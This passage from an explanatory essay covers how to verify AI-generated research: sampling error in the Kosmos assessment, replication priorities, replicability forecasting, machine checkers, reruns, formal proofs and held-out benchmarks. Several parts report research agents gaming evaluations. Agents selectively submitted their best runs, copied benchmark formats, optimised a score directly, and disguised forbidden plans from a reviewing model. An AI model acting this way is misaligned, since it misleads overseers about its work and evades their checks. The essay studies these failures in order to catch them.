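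The intervals are calculated as if the statements were a simple random sample of everything Kosmos writes, but they were not. Mitchener and colleagues call the three reports "representative" without explaining how they chose them. They told the experts that the statements were a random sample, but random sampling could only make the statements representative of those three reports. Statements from the same report also share a dataset and much of the same analysis, so their accuracy may be correlated. If each report supplied 34 statements and the correlation within each report were just 0.05, the effective sample size would be 38, and the margin of error on the overall figure would grow from about eight points to 13. Reducing this uncertainty much would require sampling more reports, with fewer statements from each.

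The scoring was also lenient in places. Experts were instructed to assume that the findings behind a synthesis statement were correct. Since about one in seven data analysis statements was wrong, some of the synthesis statements that passed may rest on false findings. Experts could also mark a statement about the literature as "supported" if some parts held up and others were inconclusive.

In the launch announcement, also titled *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) state that 79.4% of the system's conclusions are accurate, but give no margin of error. That figure is an average across different kinds of statements, more than half of which were about data analysis. For conclusions in the ordinary sense, the more relevant figure is the 57.9% accuracy for synthesis statements.

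According to Mitchener and colleagues, Kosmos builds each discovery from about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy per statement, about five of these would be wrong on average. If errors were independent, all 25 would be right only 0.3% of the time. The spot check cannot identify which claims are wrong, but its results suggest looking first at those that combine other findings.

Within weeks, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) published a smaller outside assessment, *When AI Does Science*, in which they tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed in radiation biology. They judged one well supported, one uncertain and one false. Three hypotheses from one field provide almost no information about Kosmos's failure rate, since one failure in three is compatible with any rate from 1% to 91%. The paper is more useful for its account of how they found the false hypothesis.

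### Flaws that inspection does not reveal

Acceptance sampling depends on inspectors recognizing a defective item when they examine it. A gauge will show that a bolt is too wide, but there is often no equivalent test for a research result. This is the most serious obstacle to using the factory formulas for research.

Kosmos presented a false hypothesis as a discovery, namely that cells better equipped to repair DNA before irradiation respond more strongly to it afterwards. The hypothesis fits what biologists know, but when Nusrat and Nusrat rebuilt the analysis, they found a weak correlation in the opposite direction, based on only four cell lines. They then repeated the test with 10,000 random sets of five genes, and 76% gave a correlation at least as strong. A careful reader might have objected to the four cell lines, but it took new analysis to show that the chosen genes did no better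 than random ones.

In the Kosmos assessment, an expert traced one refuted claim to mixed-up values for some of the mice, which had made a correlation look much stronger than it was. The claim read like any other in the report, and the expert found the error only by redoing the calculation.

A check can look rigorous but detect very little. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers written for *Into the Unknown*. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. The obvious test, searching the files for the number in the paper, accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers, so it detected only 5% to 13% of them. If a check detects 10% of flaws and 1% of results are flawed, the required number of checks rises from 299 to 2,995.

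Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also tests whether the surrounding text points to the right source. Of the 85 claims it certified, human annotators could trace 78, or 92%, with a 95% interval from 84% to 97%. Like the intervals for Kosmos, this one may be too narrow because the claims came from a small number of papers. The program certified only 23% of the claims it evaluated, and annotators could trace most of the others too, so a team that counted every uncertified claim as a flaw would greatly overestimate the flaw rate.

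People and models may not agree on what counts as a flaw. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different AI judge grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions, it passed twice as many as the official judge did. In Ding and colleagues' survey of research systems, two coders agreed less often on how a system had selected its results or checked their novelty than on which files it had released. A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which results are sampled, so it leaves out these disagreements.

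Factory formulas also assume a stable process, such as a machine that made good bolts this morning and will probably make good ones this afternoon. An agent may switch to a new model or a new kind of problem overnight, and last month's clean record may then be weak evidence that its new results are sound. If developers train agents to satisfy reviewers, the remaining flaws could become harder to notice, and the detection rate would fall even if the reviewers didn't change.

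Some flaws show up only when many runs are compared. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset and barely mentioned the selection. Each score was real, and a rerun with the same seed would have confirmed it, but little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection. A reviewer who samples only from submitted results could check all of them and still miss this. To catch it, the team has to sample from every run in the logs, including those the agent left out. It also has to choose the sample after the agent has finished, so that the agent has no information about which runs a person will read.

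## Choosing which results to replicate in full

Random samples measure the quality of a batch, but they are a poor way to choose results for full replication, which can cost as much as the original experiment or more. A team that can afford only a few replications should replicate where the expected loss avoided, per unit of cost, is greatest:

expected loss avoided per unit of cost = *p* × *h* × *d* ÷ *c*

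Here *p* is the probability that the result is wrong, and *h* is the harm if people or agents rely on it while it is wrong. The chance that a replication reveals the error is *d*, and *c* is what the replication costs. With made-up figures, the rule can produce a surprising order:

| Result | Probability wrong | Loss if relied on | Chance of revealing the error | Cost | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
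| Striking finding that nobody plans to use | 50% | $1,000 | 80% | $500 | $0.80 |
| Routine data filter used in 40 later experiments | 5% | $40,000 | 80% | $500 | $3.20 |
| New training method for the next model | 30% | $100,000 | 80% | $20,000 | $1.20 |

The data filter is the first result to replicate, although it is the least likely to be wrong. Replicating the training method avoids the largest total loss, $24,000, so a team with enough money should replicate both. Replicating the striking finding would cost more than it saves.

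The order also depends on which resource is scarce. If an expert needs one hour to judge the replication of the filter and two hours to judge that of the training method, the filter saves $1,600 per expert hour and the training method saves $12,000. A laboratory with plenty of computing and few experts should start with the training method.

The chance that a replication would reveal an error if there is one, *d*, is easy to overlook. If the replication uses the same unsuitable benchmark as the original, *d* is close to zero and the replication is worth almost nothing, however much is at stake. The money would be better spent on a different kind of test.

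### Replicating only positive findings

A simple version of the rule is to replicate only the experiments that appeared to work. Suppose agents try 1,000 ideas, of which 5% really work. Each experiment has 80% power, meaning it detects a working idea 80% of the time, and a 5% false positive rate, so one useless idea in 20 appears to work.

| | Working ideas | Useless ideas | Share that is useless |
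|---|---|---|---|
| Tried | 50 | 950 | 95% |
| Positive in the first experiment | 40 | about 48 | 54% |
| Positive again in the replication | 32 | about 2 | 7% |

More than half of the 88 first positive findings are false, even if the agents made no mistakes. Replicating all 88 takes less than a tenth as many experiments as the original search and removes almost all of the false ones.

This approach loses 18 of the 50 working ideas. The first experiments miss ten, and the replications wrongly reject eight more. If the team repeated all 912 negative experiments, it would recover about eight of the first ten, or one for every 114 experiments, but it would also pick up about 45 new false positives.

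The eight working ideas lost at replication are easier to save. Raising the power of each replication from 80% to 95% takes roughly 70% more runs and would keep 38 of the 40 working ideas. The team should also plan for a smaller effect than the original experiment reported, because first estimates tend to be too high. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) did this when they replicated 26 social science experiments in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They chose sample sizes that gave a 90% chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large as the original. On average, their samples were 3.5 times as large as the originals.

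The arithmetic assumes that the first experiment and the replication go wrong independently. If ten of the 48 false findings came from a leak in a benchmark that the replications also used, all ten would pass again. The final list would then have 32 working ideas and about 12 useless ones.

Replicating only positive findings can also be dangerous in safety research, where people often rely on negative ones. A company may release a model because a test found no sign of deception, and if that result is wrong, it could do far more harm than adopting a training trick that doesn't work. A negative finding can also end a line of research too early, as it might have in Kirgis and colleagues' study, where an agent tried a few warning signals and concluded that none could work. Negative findings like these should be candidates for replication because of the harm they could do if wrong, though most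 failed ideas don't need to be replicated.

### The best of many scores

The result with the highest score usually needs replication most. Suppose agents test 1,000 changes to a training method, none of which has an effect, and chance differences between seeds give the measured gains a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Most of the gains will be within a point of zero, but the largest will average about 1.6 points. The largest gain would average about 0.8 points if the agents tested ten such changes, and about 1.9 if they tested 10,000.

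Real searches include some changes that help, so a high score is still evidence in a method's favour. How much of the gain is real depends on how much the true effects vary compared with the noise. If both follow a bell curve and the average true effect is zero, then:

expected true gain = measured gain × *t*² ÷ (*t*² + *s*²)

Here *t* is the standard deviation of the true gains and *s* is that of the noise. If *t* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.5, a fifth of any measured gain is real on average. The best of 1,000 changes would have a measured gain of about 1.8 points, but the team should expect its true gain to be less than 0.4.

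The winner's score is likely to be seriously exaggerated, and relying on it could do a lot of harm because it is the result other agents are most likely to copy. The team can detect this kind of luck with little compute by testing the method on four new seeds. The average gain over those seeds has a standard deviation of 0.25 points, small enough to tell a true gain of 1.6 from zero. The team has to leave the original score out of that average, since it was the reason for choosing the method.

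Published science shows a similar decline. For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers, and 55% held up. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. They expected some decline because they had tried to replicate only positive results. In the experiments that Holzmeister and colleagues repeated, the average effect was 45% of the original. Even the 14 that replicated successfully had effects only about 70% as large as first reported.

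### Replication value

Psychologists have worked on how to choose replications for longer than AI researchers have, because they had many doubtful findings and little money to test them. *Deciding what to replicate* (Isager, van Aert and colleagues, 2020) describes a review of 85 replication reports, 68 of which explained why the researchers had chosen the study they replicated. Fifty-two mentioned the importance of the topic, 51 mentioned doubt about the existing evidence, 16 mentioned the researchers' own interests, and only four mentioned low cost or feasibility.

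Isager and colleagues turned the two most common reasons into a decision model. Let *V* be the value of knowing for certain whether a claim is true, and let *U* be the present uncertainty, from 0 (certain) to 1 (no idea either way). The claim is currently worth *V* × (1 − *U*). If a replication lowers the uncertainty to *U*′, the gain is:

*V* × (1 − *U*′) − *V* × (1 − *U*) = *V* × (*U* − *U*′)

A perfect replication would bring *U*′ to zero, for a maximum gain of *V* × *U*, which Isager and colleagues call the replication value. This value overstates the gain from a real replication, which never removes all doubt, but it can still rank claims correctly if replications of valuable, uncertain claims are about as informative as other replications.

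In this model, uncertainty is greatest when a claim is as likely to be true as false. The expected-loss rule instead gives the highest priority to results that are almost certainly wrong, because it assumes that the team will use a result unless a replication fails. But a team that already thinks a result is 95% likely to be wrong can drop it without a replication. Replicating it would be worthwhile only if a true finding would be valuable enough to justify the work for a 5% chance.

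To put numbers on the idea, Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens (2025) proposed a formula in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*:

replication value = citations ÷ (age in years + 1) × 1 ÷ √(sample size)

Citations per year are a proxy for the claim's value, and the last term is a proxy for uncertainty, which is lower for larger samples. An eight-year-old paper with 90 citations would score 1 with 100 participants and 2 with 25.

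The formula is meant to narrow a long list. Researchers first gather candidates they could replicate, then score each one, examine the highest scorers closely and choose among them. In a preliminary test, the median score was 1.01 for 167 replicated psychology studies and 0.22 for 4,071 comparison studies. Isager and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak support for the formula. It shows that psychologists tend to replicate small, well-cited studies, but those may not be the most useful ones to replicate.

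Other researchers have criticised the choice of inputs. Bekkers, in *Replication Value Increases With Transparency, Test Severity, and Societal Impact*, proposes setting priorities by a claim's effect on society, how severely the original study tested it and how much a replication could teach us. Pittelkow, Field and van Ravenzwaaij argue in *Thinking beyond RVCN* that the formula is a good starting point but oversimplifies the decision. For example, a large sample does not make up for a badly designed experiment.

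### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Another approach is to ask people which findings they expect to fail. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A final price of 0.7 can be read as a collective forecast of a 70% chance of replication. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled four such projects in *Predicting replicability*, covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. The markets correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of the findings, and surveys of the same people did so for 66%. Since 49% of the findings replicated, always predicting failure would have been right about half the time. The traders were too optimistic, with an average price of 0.63.

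Holzmeister and colleagues used a market to choose which experiments to replicate. They had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 experiments would replicate, and announced that they would replicate the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two of the others at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. A team looking for errors would therefore have found eight by replicating the bottom group and two by replicating the top group.

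The US defence research agency DARPA tested forecasting on a much larger scale in its SCORE programme. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the programme sampled claims from 3,900 papers and involved 865 researchers. Two teams collected human forecasts for 3,000 of the papers, one through surveys and prediction markets and the other through structured group discussions of each claim. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues report typical accuracies of 73% for the markets and 68% for the discussion groups. With either method, a randomly chosen finding that replicated had about a 76% chance of receiving a higher forecast than one that failed. These figures are imprecise because only 37 replications were available to test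 the forecasts.

SCORE also funded three automated systems, which would have been more useful to a laboratory with thousands of results if they had worked. In *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, Rajtmajer and colleagues report that the systems could partly reproduce the spread of human forecasts but could not distinguish findings that replicated from those that did not.

Later systems have done better. In a public competition that began in 2025, teams submitted a probability for each claim, and the organisers scored them by the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower scores were better. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. None of the ten teams beat that in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and only eight of 15 did in the third. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports a median accuracy of 63% in the second round. The Center for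 Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that 61% of the claims in the top fifth of the teams' forecasts replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. The third round used 41 claims about health behaviour, while the earlier rounds used claims from SCORE, so some of the decline may be due to the change of subject. A laboratory that trained a forecaster on published psychology would have even less reason to expect it to work on machine learning experiments.

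People may be able to improve algorithmic estimates of whether results will replicate. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti and colleagues (2026) found that markets with both human and algorithmic traders matched or beat those with only algorithmic traders, with a few exceptions.

Forecasts this accurate can help a team choose which results to replicate, but they can't replace replication. Suppose 50 of 100 results are wrong, and forecasts are correct 73% of the time for both sound and wrong results. If the team replicated the 50 results that forecasters expect to fail, it would test about 36 of the wrong ones, compared with 25 if it chose at random. It would leave the other 14 wrong results unexamined. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication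 outcomes*. Prices in their markets had a correlation of 0.43 with replication outcomes, and the researchers call the forecasts "far from perfect" and replication much more informative.

Human forecasts also take up the time that a laboratory is trying to save. Each trader in Holzmeister and colleagues' market started with tokens worth $50, for a total of $8,100, or almost $200 per study, not counting the value of the traders' time. An agent's attempt to replicate a machine learning paper can cost less than that. Markets make more sense for the few results that would take thousands of dollars or days of expert work to replicate.

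### Replacing citations and *p*-values

Most of these methods need information that a new AI-run experiment lacks. An experiment that finished an hour ago has no citations and hasn't appeared in a journal. If the same model ran all the experiments, none of them has an author with a separate reputation.

The lack of a *p*-value may matter more. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's next-generation social science programme* describes a market on 22 new hypotheses that had no earlier *p*-value. It found little evidence that researchers could predict the outcomes, though there were only 39 participants. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, a rule based on the *p*-value alone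 classified 76% of claims correctly, compared with 69% for the final market prices. Much of what forecasters know about a finding may therefore come from its statistics.

A laboratory can produce its own substitutes for these inputs, provided that its agents keep good records:

| Published research | AI-run experiment |
|---|---|
| Citations per year | Later experiments and decisions that depend on the result |
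| Number of participants | Number of seeds and test questions |
| *p*-value | Variation across seeds, adjusted for how many attempts the logs show |
| Reputation of authors and journal | Flaw rate in earlier checks of the same model, codebase and type of task |

The number of dependent experiments is a better guide than citations to how much harm an error could do, because an experiment needs the dataset it loads, while a paper may cite another only out of politeness. The count should include indirect dependence. If three experiments use a data filter and ten more build on each of the three, a mistake in the filter could affect 33 experiments. Dividing the count by the square root of the number of seeds, as in the psychologists' formula, would give a rough score. The filter would score 16.5 with four seeds, and a result with one seed and nine dependents would score 9.

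Nobody has shown that such a score picks the right experiments. It also gives equal weight to everything that depends on a result, although one decision to release a model may matter more than 100 abandoned experiments. A new result has no dependents yet, and a replication can only improve decisions that people have not yet made. Isager and colleagues face the same difficulty with citations, so they use past citations to predict future ones. A laboratory can do better by updating the score whenever another agent starts to use the result.

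Choosing which results to replicate in full requires a record of which results depend on which others. Mo proposes that research tools log these links automatically, connecting each analysis to its data and each conclusion to the experiments behind it. When something early in the chain changes, the system would flag everything that depends on it for review. The record would miss some connections. For example, if an agent drops an idea because of a finding it read on a shared forum, that decision leaves no trace in the code.

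### Mo's tiers and checkpoints

Mo also proposes a way to divide reviewers' attention without calculating an expected loss for every result. Every result goes through automatic checks of its format, consistency and basic statistics. People then inspect a random sample, along with anything the checks flagged. Only high-stakes claims get a full human review.

Besides these tiers, Mo wants checkpoints at which an agent has to stop until a person has reviewed its work. Four kinds of event would trigger one:

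- The agent moves to a new stage, for example from exploring ideas to testing a hypothesis.
- Its confidence falls below a set level.
- It has used a set amount of computing or run a set number of experiments.
- Its output departs from the expected pattern.

Agents could explore freely between checkpoints and face stricter review before asserting a claim. This suits the case of the 1,000 ideas, where most results are failures that nobody will use. The checkpoints also limit how much work an agent can build on a mistake before somebody looks. Mo warns that the tiers could become a bureaucratic bottleneck, so the triggers need to be set carefully. If an agent runs 200 experiments a week, a limit of ten between checkpoints would stop it 20 times a week.

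Reserving full replication for high-stakes claims depends on somebody recognising those claims when they appear, which may be before the stakes are clear. Suppose an agent needs an automatic grader for a test of honesty. It tries two on 200 answers, finds that they agree on 97%, and chooses the cheaper one. That grader fails to detect a type of evasive answer that was rare among the 200. Months later, the company releases a model partly because the grader gave it a high honesty score.

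None of the four triggers would have stopped the agent when it chose the grader. The agent was still exploring and was confident, the comparison needed few resources, and 97% agreement looked normal. The comparison would also have passed the automatic checks. A random sample might have included it, but a reviewer who repeated it on similar answers would have found the same agreement. The claim would not have qualified for full review, because at that point it only supported a choice of tool.

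The expected-loss rule would have failed at the same moment. Say the comparison had a 5% chance of being wrong, a replication had a 50% chance of revealing the error, and the worst likely outcome was $500 of wasted experiments. A replication would then have avoided an expected loss of $12.50, far less than its $200 cost. When the company considers releasing the model, the possible loss might be $1 million, so the same replication would avoid an expected loss of $25,000, even though the original experiment has not changed.

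A team can catch such cases by working backwards from each important decision. Mo's links run from early results to later ones so that a correction can spread. The team could also follow these links backwards to list every result a decision rests on, and raise the priority of each. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, and consider this one of the easier oversight metrics to start with. With such a record, reviewers would know which decisions to trace.

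A release may depend on many results. If there are 20, each 95% likely to be right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 36%. Replicating all of them at $200 each would cost $4,000, which is small compared with the possible loss. But the team would have to do this work just before a release, when the pressure to skip it is greatest. It could spread the work out by naming the tests that will inform a release in advance and tracing their dependencies early.

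### Keeping some choices random

Any priority rule relies on estimates of which results are likely to be wrong and which ones matter. If a team replicates only the results that the rule selects, it learns nothing about the rest. Errors in those can persist for years, and the rule will seem to work well because the team finds only failures that the rule predicted. In a study by Holzmeister and colleagues, two of the 12 findings that traders trusted most failed to replicate, and a team that replicated only the 12 they trusted least would have missed both failures.

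Suppose a team can replicate ten of its agents' 200 results each week. It could choose eight by priority and draw two at random from the remaining 192. Each random choice then represents 96 results when the team estimates the overall flaw rate. Even if all 60 random replications succeed over 30 weeks, the flaw rate among low-priority results could still be as high as 5%, or higher if replications miss some flaws. Quicker checks on randomly chosen results, such as reading their logs, can add evidence between replications.

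Random selection also affects behaviour. Holzmeister and colleagues chose two of the studies to replicate at random. Otherwise, traders would have had no reason to trade honestly on experiments in the middle of the price range, because nobody was going to replicate them. The researchers increased the payments for unlikely selections to keep the incentive equal. Similarly, if training rewards research agents for results that survive review, and reviewers never replicate results with few dependents or modest scores, agents may learn to take shortcuts in those experiments. If every result has a small chance of replication, agents cannot count on such shortcuts going unchecked.

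## How far machine checking reduces the human workload

A team with too few reviewers can have a machine check every result first and ask people to review only the ones it flags. This saves less reviewer time if the machine flags many sound results, and any flawed results it misses get no human review.

### A filter in front of human reviewers

Suppose agents produce 10,000 results, of which 200 are flawed. A checker with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate flags 180 of the flawed results and 980 of the 9,800 sound ones. People then review 1,160 results instead of 10,000, which cuts their work by 88%, and 20 flawed results pass. In general:

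share of results flagged = *f* × *d* + (1 − *f*) × *a*

Here *f* is the flaw rate, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false alarm rate. When most results are sound, the false alarm rate has far more effect on the workload than the detection rate:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Results flagged | Reduction in human work | Flawed results that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 278 | 97% | 20 |
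| 90% | 10% | 1,160 | 88% | 20 |
| 90% | 30% | 3,120 | 69% | 20 |
| 50% | 10% | 1,080 | 89% | 100 |

The checker in the last row misses half of all flaws but saves slightly more work than the one in the second row, so a team that judged checkers by the hours they save would choose the worse one.

The 88% saving is relative to reviewing every result, but the five reviewers in the earlier example can check only 50 of the 200 results that their agents finish each week. If four of the 200 are flawed, a random 50 will include one of them on average. With the filter in the second row, the reviewers could check all of the roughly 23 flagged results in less than half their time, and these would include 3.6 of the four flawed ones on average. At a 30% false alarm rate, the reviewers would have about 62 flagged results a week and would fall behind again.

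All this assumes that reviewers recognise every flawed result that reaches them. If they catch only 80%, people and machine together catch 72% of the flawed results, and 56 of the 200 get through. Reviewers may also grow careless, because about five of every six flagged results are sound. Checking a flagged result can take less time than an ordinary review if the machine points to a specific line of code, or more if it gives only a vague warning.

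The 20 flawed results that pass are hard to find. They make up 0.23% of the 8,840 unflagged results, so reviewers would need about 1,300 random checks for a 95% chance of finding even one (about 1,230 if they allow for the size of the batch). That is more work than reviewing everything the machine flagged. The five reviewers together have time for 27 extra checks a week, so it would take them almost a year. A team therefore can't confirm a checker's detection rate from the results it passes without a lot of extra reviewing, and has to test the checker on results with known flaws.

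### Detection rates on planted and real errors

According to the Polish technology site Geekweek, a preprint from autumn 2026 by a team under Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California extended a 2008 experiment on error detection in reports of clinical trials. In the original experiment, 607 reviewers read reports without knowing that they contained planted errors, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients to treatments at random. The reviewers found 27% of the errors. Rust's team gave the same task to 15 language models. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and even the weakest model found more than half. The average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes, depending on the model.

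The comparison is unfair to the human reviewers. Nobody asked them to list every error, so many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. Some of the standards the models applied were also not yet in wide use in 2008. The models' own score is harder to dismiss. They might have memorised the old reports, but detection reached 99% on 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended.

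The models also reported faults in 14% to 29% of the unaltered controls. A checker with a false alarm rate in that range and a 96% detection rate would flag between about 1,560 and 3,030 of the 10,000 results in the example. Human work would fall by 70% to 84%, and eight flawed results would pass. Some of the alarms on the controls may have been justified, since the fault the models reported most often was that a trial's conclusions went beyond its results, but a person would have to read each one to find out.

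Clinical trials suit machine checking unusually well because they follow strict written standards, which make departures easy to define. Even so, progress has been recent. In November 2025, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* tested models against the reporting guidelines for such trials and found that the models could recognise well-reported items but could not reliably detect omissions or flaws in method.

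Planted errors may be easier to find than errors that experts made and overlooked. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a 2025 benchmark, tested models on 91 real errors from 83 published papers, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model scored only about 21%, and a model's confidence was a weak guide to whether it was right. Today's models would probably do much better, so the gap between 21% and 96% reflects newer models as well as easier errors. The complaints people post when they can't get published code to work are another source of real flaws. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used such complaints to test agents on a large set of recent machine learning work.

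Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on past claude.ai bugs, a harder test than planted errors. The reviewer would have caught a third of these bugs. Existing checks had already missed them all, so this result is a better guide than the 96% figure to what a machine adds to existing review. But the test does not show how often the reviewer objects to sound code, so it can't be used to estimate how much work the reviewer would save or create for a team.

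A checker also needs a threshold for which errors matter. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that such a search found an average of 5.9 objective errors per paper, in formulas, calculations or figures, at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. If errors fell on papers at random, more than 99% of papers would have at least one. Even an accurate checker would then save almost no work if it flagged every paper with an error. To be useful, it has to separate a wrong sign in a footnote from one that overturns the main claim, which requires judging the research as well as the text.

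### Reruns by agents

An agent can also check a result by running the code again, the skill that CORE-Bench tests. Anthropic reports that success on CORE-Bench rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But Salunkhe and colleagues point out that the benchmark contains only papers that are known to reproduce. A high score therefore shows that agents raise few false alarms when the code works and the paper is right, but not whether they would notice a paper that is wrong.

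Agents fail much more often on papers that nobody has selected this way. Researchers at SAI Labs ran agents on 168 papers accepted for oral presentation at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded the supporting materials, reran experiments where possible and compared the results with the published ones. According to Qazinform, 92 of the papers had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34 of these, and more than 80% of the claims in only eight.

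The agent may be at fault, as with failed replications, so these counts do not show how many of the papers are wrong. If a team had sent the other 58 papers to experts, the reruns would have reduced the number of reviews by only 37%.

*ReproBridge* (2026) sorts failures by cause. It started with 742 prominent ICML 2026 papers, kept the 241 that had code and were not purely theoretical, and drew 50 of those at random. It dropped 14 because of missing materials, heavy computing needs or reliance on closed models. For the remaining 36 papers, 70% of 1,463 measurements agreed numerically with the published figures. It separated the other 434 into numerical disagreements and failures to run the code or obtain enough computing. Only a numerical disagreement is evidence against the paper, so experts could start there. The 70% applies only to papers with usable code, which were a minority of the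 original list.

Comparing several independent attempts can also expose an agent's mistakes. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers, with about three attempts per paper. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so at least one team must have been wrong in each case, unless the teams had tested different versions of the claim. Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organisers rechecked every alleged falsification, so the automated verdicts were not final in the cases that mattered most.

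A competent attempt to reproduce a result can still miss the published number, because a paper rarely spells out every choice. The Russian-language article *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026) describes a test on 14 astronomy papers in which researchers ran 12 reasonable versions of one analysis. The answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years), and only one version matched the published value of about 2.70. The original paper had stated the correction that produced the match, but the agents did not recognise its importance until they saw its effect in the runs. With 12 versions, one could also have matched by luck, so the match does not prove that an agent followed the original reasoning.

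Someone must also decide whether a rerun succeeded. Salunkhe and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 for this, and it scored figures copied from the paper as zero. Three people then graded 396 runs without seeing the model's scores. The model's agreement with them on successful reproductions had an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. F1 combines the share of the model's successes that the people also accepted with the share of the people's successes that the model found. If the two shares were equal, the people would have rejected about 13 of the 73 runs that the model passed.

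### Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof is much easier for a machine to check. When an author writes a claim and its proof in a language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the steps before it, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. People don't have to read the argument to know it is valid, even if it is thousands of lines long. A kernel would have caught the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts.

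People still have to check that the formal statement matches what the author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that a business can never lose money, and writes the claim as "revenue minus cost is at least zero", with both amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement is then true even of a business that loses money, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof. A statement can also be provable just because its assumptions contradict each other, since any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

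The reader has to check every definition the formal statement uses and any axioms the author added. This may take little time for a claim about familiar objects whose definitions come from a library that many mathematicians already use. If a referee needs 40 hours to check an ordinary proof and two hours to check a formal statement, 100 papers would take 200 hours instead of 4,000. Machine checking would save much less time on a new theory with hundreds of lines of its own definitions.

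A valid proof can still have faults that the kernel does not check for, such as failing to credit earlier work. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results from OpenAI's Astra used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had claimed that there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade, and later changed the wording.

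Few claims in machine learning are suited to proof. A proof could show that a program never puts test examples into its training data, but not that a training method makes a language model honest, because nobody has a formal definition of honesty.

### Scoring on held-out tests

For claims that need an experiment, the closest equivalent is an automatic score on test questions that the agent never sees. Chen and colleagues used such scores in August 2026 to evaluate their agents' 1,601 methods for reducing ten alignment failures.

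For each failure, the agents tried to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks. Like PGR in the weak-to-strong study, each benchmark score was the share of a gap that a method closed, here the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one.

The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, its ordinary average would be 57% but its geometric mean only 40%. A method that achieved nothing on one benchmark scored zero overall, so agents could not succeed by exploiting a single test. A separate program scored the methods and disqualified any that clearly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

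Another benchmark tested whether the improvement carried over to new questions. The agents' instructions didn't mention it, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. The top method for each of the ten failures beat the original model on this benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the winners. They tested the winners with Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods improved behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length.

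Machine checking greatly reduces how much people have to read. The study selected one method for each failure, so a team that wanted to use them would need to study only ten of the 1,601 methods in detail. Much of the human work moves to choosing and validating the benchmarks before the agents start. That work matters a great deal, because when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

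Agents still tried to get around this system. Most of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating were the resubmissions described earlier. In ten cases the agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed proposals (some cases involved more than one type of cheating). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, by luckily repeating a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs.

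Held-out tests also work only for failures that somebody knows how to measure. A new or rare failure may have no benchmark, and some may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each test slow and expensive. Independent tests can also run out. In an early trial on a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, the agent optimised the Petri score directly, and the result approached that of the released model (65% against 72%). But Petri could then no longer serve as an independent test, as it did in the main experiment.

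### Errors that the producer and the checker share

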